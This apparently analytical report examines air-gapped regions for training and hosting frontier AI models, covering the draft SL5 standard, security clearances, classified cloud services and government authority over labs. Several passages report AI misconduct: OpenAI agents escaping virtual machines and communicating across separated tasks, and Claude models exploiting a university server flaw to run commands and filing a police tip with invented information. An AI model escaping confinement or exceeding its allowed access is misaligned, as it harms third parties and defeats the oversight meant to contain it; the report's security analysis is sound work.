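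The rules of the Weight Enclave cause a different kind of delay. If a model's error rate jumps during training in an ordinary cluster, an engineer can open a session on one of the machines, look at the data it was processing, try a fix and check the result within minutes. In an enclave, the engineer has to write a diagnostic program elsewhere, test it, get it signed and send it in. If the result raises a new question, the engineer has to repeat the process.

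Testing outside the air-gapped region is imperfect because engineers can't take the protected weights out to reproduce a fault, and a smaller model may not show it. Good diagnostic tools, written and signed before the run, would save much of the debugging time, but nobody can anticipate every problem in a model larger than any they have trained before.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that separating AI data centers from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they are located. According to UNN, he called the overhead huge and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

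The draft SL5 standard allows the outer network to include city offices, so researchers could stay in San Francisco. However, they would have to work in secure rooms without their phones and could not log in from home. Most of them would rarely need the enclave, because final training runs are only a small part of a lab's research computing.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that developers must put weights on research infrastructure to train new models, which makes the infrastructure and its credentials targets for attackers. Under the SL5 draft's arrangement, protected weights still sit on infrastructure that researchers use, but fewer people and programs can reach them.

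The draft lets AI models run their own experiments on the outer network, which could ease the burden further. If models do most of the programming, people need less interactive access and the delays matter less. But this depends on confining the models. OpenAI's agents escaped from some of the virtual machines meant to hold them and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. The company now says developers shouldn't rely on such confinement alone for highly capable models. On the SL5 Network, an escaped model would still be behind the air gap, but it could interfere with other research.

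Adler is therefore probably wrong that everyone would have to move, but right about the size of the burden. Secure offices, screened imports and slower debugging would all take up researchers' time. He is also right about acting alone, because a lab that accepted these delays while its competitors did not would fall behind. If a government imposed the same rules on every domestic lab, that disadvantage would mostly disappear among those labs but remain against foreign ones.

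### Evaluation without the live web

Evaluating a model usually requires only a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. Operators can load both into the region in advance, and the scores they export take up very little space. Sample answers take up more space and reveal more about the model. Tests of browsing agents are the main exception, because the live web changes and its websites respond in ways that a saved copy may not reproduce.

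Anthropic accepted that limitation in the same month as OpenAI. It said in an October 9 report that it was restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

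Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes took unauthorized actions on real websites. In one case, a model encountered an error in a university's scientific tool, found a flaw, and used it to run commands on the server. In another, a model submitted a police tip form with invented information, which the recipient's system flagged as spam. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal effects and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

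The company also tested automatic blocking tools against the known cases, and the tools stopped all of them. This is weak evidence that they would stop new cases, since developers can design a tool around examples they have already seen. Cutting off live access is safer in the meantime because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will try.

Anthropic's announced restrictions apply to evaluations, while OpenAI's also cover frontier training. Anthropic is also reviewing its training environments and removing or repairing those that reward models for getting around limits on their tools.

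Offline evaluation can miss behavior that matters for safety. Anthropic discovered this behavior because its models had encountered real websites with real flaws. A saved copy of the university's page would have shown an error message but probably wouldn't have included a server to break into. Developers who test offline have to build realistic opportunities to misbehave into their simulations, or they may release a model without learning how it acts when it has one.

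### Finished models in classified regions

Several frontier companies already offer their models in isolated regions. Anthropic's Claude runs in AWS's Top Secret cloud, and OpenAI's models run in Azure Government Top Secret. Google offers Gemini on its air-gapped Distributed Cloud, and Cirrascale, which rents out AI computing, offers it on an appliance that works offline.

Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs a terabyte of memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte GPUs has about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves some room for users' conversations. The region could start with one such server and add more to handle many users, whereas a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips.

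Hosting is also easier because the transfer goes into the region. The developer trains the model in a connected data center, and someone carries the finished weights in. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes less than 15 minutes. The process repeats with each new version.

Claude is deployed in AWS's Top Secret cloud, and OpenAI's models are deployed in Azure's classified cloud. These deployments show that developers will place closed models' weights on classified infrastructure that another company runs. They are not evidence that either region has a training cluster or that researchers could work there.

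Such deployments may also need the developer's continued involvement. In its statement on an agreement with the Defense Department, OpenAI (2026) says that it deploys only through the cloud, keeps full control over its safety systems and keeps OpenAI staff with security clearances "in the loop". A developer that insists on these terms needs people who can work in the government's environment after delivering the model, though far fewer than it would need for training.

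Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud shows that a frontier company can run its model on racks in someone else's building, though those racks are suited to running models, not training them. Cirrascale's appliance goes further, since the customer needs neither a cloud region nor a connection to one. But a developer that sends such machines to more places has to rely on the security of more buildings, and an attacker with an appliance in a private room could work on it for months.

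A hosted model can also work without the live web, though its information will be older. Search Engine Roundtable quotes an OpenAI help page about "offline web search", which lets eligible ChatGPT workspaces search OpenAI's indexed and saved pages, although ChatGPT itself still runs online. An isolated region could offer a similar service if someone regularly brought in a new copy of the pages, and users' searches would then stay inside the region.

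### Copies for the public

A company that serves the public has to make its model reachable over the internet. OpenAI argues that nearly all the benefit of model weights to society comes from using them online, and acknowledges that online use also makes them a target for hackers.

Companies usually serve a model by copying its weights to many machines in several ordinary regions, so that users get quick answers and the service survives a failure. Suppose a company uses 500 megawatts for this, or about 250,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. There would be about 31,000 copies in memory if each occupies eight chips, or about 3,500 if each is spread over 72. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the site with the weakest security, so the enclave where the company trained the model no longer protects the weights.

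The company could instead keep the weights in the enclave and send out only the answers. That works for a limited number of researchers, but a popular public service would need an outbound connection too fast to delay someone stealing the weights. Confidential computing would help protect copies of the weights in ordinary cloud regions, though not yet against the most capable states.

A third possibility is to serve a smaller model, perhaps trained on the larger one's answers, and keep the larger one inside the air gap. The company would then lose only the smaller model in a theft. But it would give up revenue from its best model, and competitors might offer the public something better.

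A company that later released its model would still benefit from isolation during development. Isolation would protect the weights until release, which can be a long time. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Isolation would also protect versions that are never released. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so a thief could get a more dangerous model than the one on sale. Training methods and data can stay on the isolated network permanently.

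OpenAI describes three stages in a model's development: research in confined environments, practical use by employees, and release outside the company. Each move between stages requires a safety review. OpenAI relies heavily on confinement during research, then depends more on the model's own good behavior and the controls around it as the model gains broader access. The offline rule for training therefore doesn't keep the finished model offline.

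Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of this conflict by writing mainly for labs that use AI to automate their own research. Such a lab's users are its employees and other AI systems on the outer SL5 Network. The products are mostly plans, code and experimental results, which take up far less space than the weights. The lab can use its best model intensively without placing a copy on the internet. It would still need money, which it might earn by selling older models from ordinary data centers while keeping the newest inside.

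A lab that trained its model in a classified region would also have trouble moving the model out to sell it. Officials generally have to review information before it moves from a classified network to a less sensitive one, and no one can inspect a trillion weights and confirm that none of them encode a secret. The lab would probably have to prove instead that no classified information had entered the training data, which would be much easier in a separate region that had never held any.

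## Who would staff an isolated frontier region, and who would have authority over it?

An isolated region needs operators to replace failed parts, install updates and run the control plane. It also needs researchers to write the training code, plan experiments and study the model. Cloud providers already employ operators with security clearances, and they need relatively few of them. Oracle estimates about 50 for one of its isolated regions, though a frontier training cluster would probably need several hundred. A frontier laboratory can have thousands of researchers, many of whom are not American citizens.

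In an American classified region, both groups need a government clearance. In a private isolated region, the laboratory and the provider decide whom to trust, within the limits of export and employment law.

### How an American gets a clearance

Individuals can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), and the job must require access to classified information.

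The contractor also needs a clearance, which it gets through the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the government's system for companies that handle classified information. An agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it for specific classified work. Officials then examine whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its senior managers need personal clearances. A laboratory with large foreign investors might have to keep them away from the classified part of its business.

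The applicant fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, checks the answers against records and interviews people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings under published guidelines and decides whether the applicant is eligible.

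People with security clearances used to face a new investigation about every five years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these investigations with automated record checks that alert officials to events such as an arrest. ClearanceJobs, a job board and news site for cleared workers, reports about 984,000 industry enrollments in DCSA's program.

DCSA's average times for industry applicants, reported in September 2026, were:

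| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Other published figures are lower because they cover different cases or only part of the process. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 and 227 days earlier in the year, but those figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 60 days for Top Secret cases in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, but that figure covers only the investigation and also leaves out the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages include many military recruits, whose cases differ from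 contractors'.

These numbers are approximate. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a job board's blog.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers begin their jobs after a preliminary decision, while the full investigation continues. In a classified region, this helps only if the decision includes interim access to classified information. A researcher without that access would have to do unclassified work elsewhere for up to eight months, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months.

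The capacity to conduct security clearance investigations is a smaller problem than delay. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had more than 152,000 pending investigations in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, so a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would add little more than 1 percent to its caseload. A government that wanted the project to succeed could have those researchers investigated first.

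### What vetting can find

Investigators are good at finding problems that leave records or witnesses, such as hidden debts, criminal charges, undisclosed foreign ties and false claims about past jobs. They are much worse at discovering intentions. A foreign intelligence service could choose a recruit with a clean history, and an honest employee could change sides years later. Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked intelligence on Discord, held a Top Secret clearance.

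Continuous vetting shortens the time between checks, and the Performance Accountability Council says its alerts still reveal unreported information. But a secret meeting with a foreign officer leaves no court or credit record to trigger an alert. Officials also need time to follow up on the alerts they receive. The backlog of continuous-vetting cases needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Industry representatives told DCSA that some people with unresolved cases were still working in trusted positions, according to ClearanceJobs.

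A security clearance also doesn't test competence. Microsoft's escorts, for example, entered commands they couldn't evaluate. An AI company would need its own ways to check whether cleared operators understood the code they were running.

### Researchers who can't get one

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. In rare cases, the government grants a foreigner limited access to specific information, but not at the Top Secret level. The citizenship requirement would exclude a substantial part of a frontier laboratory's staff, though companies don't publish the exact share.

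Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This is the best available proxy for the share of noncitizens, but it is an upper-end guide because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. If half of the 70 percent were citizens, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would still have 700 who could not get a clearance.

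China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. MacroPolo, a former think tank, found that 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had studied in China as undergraduates. Researchers from China who have become US citizens can apply for a clearance, but close relatives or property in China would probably lead to more questions and a longer wait.

*Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), from the same job board as the article on DCSA, cites government figures of 3.7 million cleared people at the end of fiscal year 2023, about 1.26 million of them at the Top Secret level. These totals include soldiers, analysts and administrators, and there is no public count of cleared engineers who can run large AI clusters.

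The pay premium for cleared staff gives a rough idea of the shortage. The guide puts it at $30,000 to $45,000 for mid-career staff with a Top Secret clearance and access to the most sensitive intelligence. A frontier laboratory could easily afford that for a few hundred operators. Finding cleared people who can invent new training methods would be much harder, since most cleared workers do other jobs.

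### Could the researchers stay outside?

Researchers who use an ordinary data center rarely need to touch a server. They connect over a network, and operators on site handle the hardware. Agencies use AWS's Top Secret regions the same way, from rooms that may be hundreds of miles away.

In a classified region, researchers need clearances and have to work in approved rooms even if they never enter the machine hall, because reading data on a classified network counts as access to it. Uncleared researchers could write code on internet-connected computers and hand it to cleared colleagues to run, but they couldn't see the model's outputs or errors unless someone reviewed and released them.

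That arrangement might work for a narrow project, such as adapting a finished model to government data. For frontier development, the reviews would take too long, and the operators would be in the same position as Microsoft's escorts.

A laboratory has more choice in a private isolated region because it can match each person's vetting to what that person can access. Researchers who never use the enclave would still need some vetting, since they would know the training methods and could hide malicious code in an experiment.

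### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

Until Amazon launched this service in June 2026, cleared companies had to build most of the computing for their own classified work themselves.

Amazon says the service is open to members of the National Industrial Security Program overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), including defense contractors, federally funded research centers and certain university laboratories. The service has a provisional Impact Level 6 authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency and is available only in the Secret-East region. Customers follow the same DCSA rules that cover classified systems on their own premises. Amazon guides each customer through DCSA's approval, then connects its existing secure facility to the region over a private line.

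Amazon promises that a customer can set up a new classified environment in days rather than months. The months refer to buying hardware and building facilities, so the comparison leaves out the time needed to obtain a company clearance, employ
clearances and DCSA's approval. Konkel reports that Amazon and the two defense agencies spent years preparing the service, which suggests that dealing with the rules took more work than setting up the hardware.

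An AI laboratory probably couldn't train an ordinary commercial model there, although this is an inference because no published rule settles the question. Amazon describes the service as being for "contractor-owned classified workloads", and to join the NISP a laboratory would need a classified contract, or at least a sponsor with classified work for it. The laboratory couldn't declare its own weights Secret, because under the executive order on classification, officials can generally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced.

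If a government agency hired a laboratory to train a model on classified data, however, the work would fit the service's description, and the laboratory could bring in unclassified code and data. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* shows that laboratories already make special versions of their models for such customers, but not that Anthropic trained them in a classified region.

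A laboratory might try to use one government contract to justify a much larger commercial run. DCSA would have little reason to approve this, and other customers would object to losing the capacity. Even with approval, the laboratory would still have to get its weights out of a classified network afterward.

### Renting a room

Companies without their own secure facility can rent one. Westway Services Group leases rooms that meet ICD 705 and already connect to AWS's Top Secret cloud. AWS says that approved companies can get access in weeks, while building and accrediting a facility and its network can take more than three years. Both figures come from Westway's partner, but the time saving is plausible because the rooms and lines already exist.

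Westway lists sites in Herndon and Chantilly, Virginia; St. Louis, Missouri; and Aurora, Colorado, with another planned for Huntsville, Alabama. None is in California, where most frontier laboratories are headquartered. A laboratory could move a team of 20 to Virginia for a government project, but moving 2,000 researchers would be much harder.

Users who rent the room avoid having to build their own, but they still need clearances and a sponsor. In its announcement, AWS offers access to existing cloud services but does not promise a training cluster.

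### Vetting by the laboratory itself

The draft SL5 standard avoids clearances by having the laboratory vet its own people. It assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave the full definitions to a separate document, but the draft gives the main steps:

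| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel and two-person approval of sensitive operations |
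| SenL-5 | Same kinds of interviews, repeated every 13 months, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form but limited to sources that a company can lawfully use. Each level adds to the obligations of the one before it.

The rules for secure rooms could make the system much more demanding than the table suggests. Only people at SenL-5 may enter these rooms without an escort, and all access to the SL5 Network must be from inside one. Read literally, these rules would require all 2,000 researchers to have either SenL-5 status or a constant escort, including those in a city office who never use the weights. The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of weights, so a later version may need a separate rule for offices.

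Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say laboratories may need government help. A company can't search intelligence files to learn whether a foreign service has been in contact with an applicant. The draft suggests providing this help through classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal powers.

In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must generally give the applicant written notice, get their consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, according to Just Security. An employer would not want to show a suspected foreign agent the evidence against them.

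NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, offers a partial solution. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists help with vetting as one possible service. Officials could check an applicant against secret records and give the company only a recommendation.

For a private frontier region, this combination looks better than requiring clearances for everyone. It would keep foreign researchers eligible and give the laboratory information it can't obtain alone. But it would also give the government influence over hiring, and rejected researchers might never learn why they were turned down.

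Whether foreign researchers could work in the region would still depend on export rules. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign persons, so these rules exclude fewer people than the citizenship rule for clearances. Companies in other industries manage the risk of breaking export rules with technology control plans, which set out who may use which technology. Just Security recommends these plans for AI laboratories, with light checks for most staff and much stricter ones for people who can move model weights.

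### Who can stop the work?

In a provider-run classified region, three parties would have power over a training run. The laboratory directs the training, and the provider can interrupt it through the control plane. The government decides which people, rooms and systems may handle classified information, and can inspect them.

The government could stop the project without access to the control plane, by suspending the researchers' clearances or withdrawing its approval of the system. The machines would still work, but nobody at the laboratory could lawfully use them. The provider would probably cooperate, because the government is its customer and regulator in all its classified regions.

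A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how a relationship between an AI company and the government can break down. Anthropic's Claude entered classified systems in late 2024 through a platform run by the software company Palantir, according to Scientific American. The department later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

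Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. On February 27, 2026, he instead ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude, and barred other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

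In the case, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into the models the Pentagon was running and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). That is what one would expect of a model in someone else's isolated region, because isolation protects the customer from the developer as well as from hackers.

Courts have disagreed about the government's supply risk designations of Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

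On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation under a different law. The majority said the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not think the government had to show bad motives. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on November 18. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

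Under the ruling, the Pentagon can for now exclude a laboratory from its supply chain over what the laboratory might do to future versions of its model. An air gap can't remove that concern, because the customer still needs updates from the developer.

Anthropic lost customers in this dispute, but it could keep developing its models because its training clusters were elsewhere. A laboratory that did all its training in a classified region could have lost access to its computers and perhaps its newest weights at the same time. Its own encryption keys would stop others from reading saved weights, but its staff would still be shut out of the building.

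The government can still restrict access to a laboratory's models if the laboratory stays out of classified regions. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order took effect immediately and didn't involve accreditation. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30 after negotiations.

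### How far the state should be involved

Nevo proposes involving the government, and the best reason to do so is that private companies lack the powers to stop the attackers that SL5 assumes. Companies can't learn from secret sources that an employee or a supplier is compromised. With government accreditation, they would also no longer certify their own secure rooms.

Some cooperation between developers and the US government already exists. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Early access gives the government more reason to help protect new models and more opportunity to make demands of their developers.

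One objection is that citizenship rules would push foreign researchers toward competitors, including Chinese ones, and the laboratory might lose more from their departure than it gained in security. Another is that officials who control access to the only sufficiently secure training sites could favor laboratories that accept their terms of use. They could also delay clearances to punish a laboratory that criticized them, and a court might need months to decide whether the delay was unlawful.

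These dangers depend on how much the laboratory gives up. If the government helped vet staff and independent inspectors checked a privately owned site, the laboratory would get much of the security benefit and keep its machines. Moving fully into a classified region makes sense mainly for models the government is paying for.

A laboratory that does move in should first negotiate the terms for leaving. The contract could require notice before the government withdraws access, time to finish or save a training run, and a tested procedure for returning weights that contain no classified information. These terms would reduce the risk of a sudden loss, though a government might try to override them by invoking national security.

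### Laboratories and sites abroad

Non-American laboratories have a weaker position in this system. A foreign company can't join the NISP directly. An American subsidiary would have to shield its classified work from its foreign owner, so the parent company's researchers would be largely unable to work on the model. The SL5 project at IST is also meant for American laboratories.

A laboratory in France or Japan would more realistically ask its own government for vetting and accreditation. It could install a package such as Oracle's Isolated Region in its own country, but the system would still depend on American software and chips, as most of Europe's sovereign clouds do.

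American laboratories that build abroad have to hire local technicians, whom the American clearance system doesn't cover, or bring in American staff at great expense. The host government controls the police, the power supply and the courts. DISA's requirement of exclusive US jurisdiction would also rule out IL6 for an ordinary commercial site abroad.

Export controls are another risk, since an order like the one Anthropic received in June would have stopped it from sending those models to a foreign site and might have locked out the foreign staff already working there. The site could also be physically attacked. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as a way to hurt their rivals. An air gap does not protect a site from missiles or from a change in the host government's policy.

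Sites abroad can still be useful for running less sensitive models or for adding capacity when power is scarce at home.
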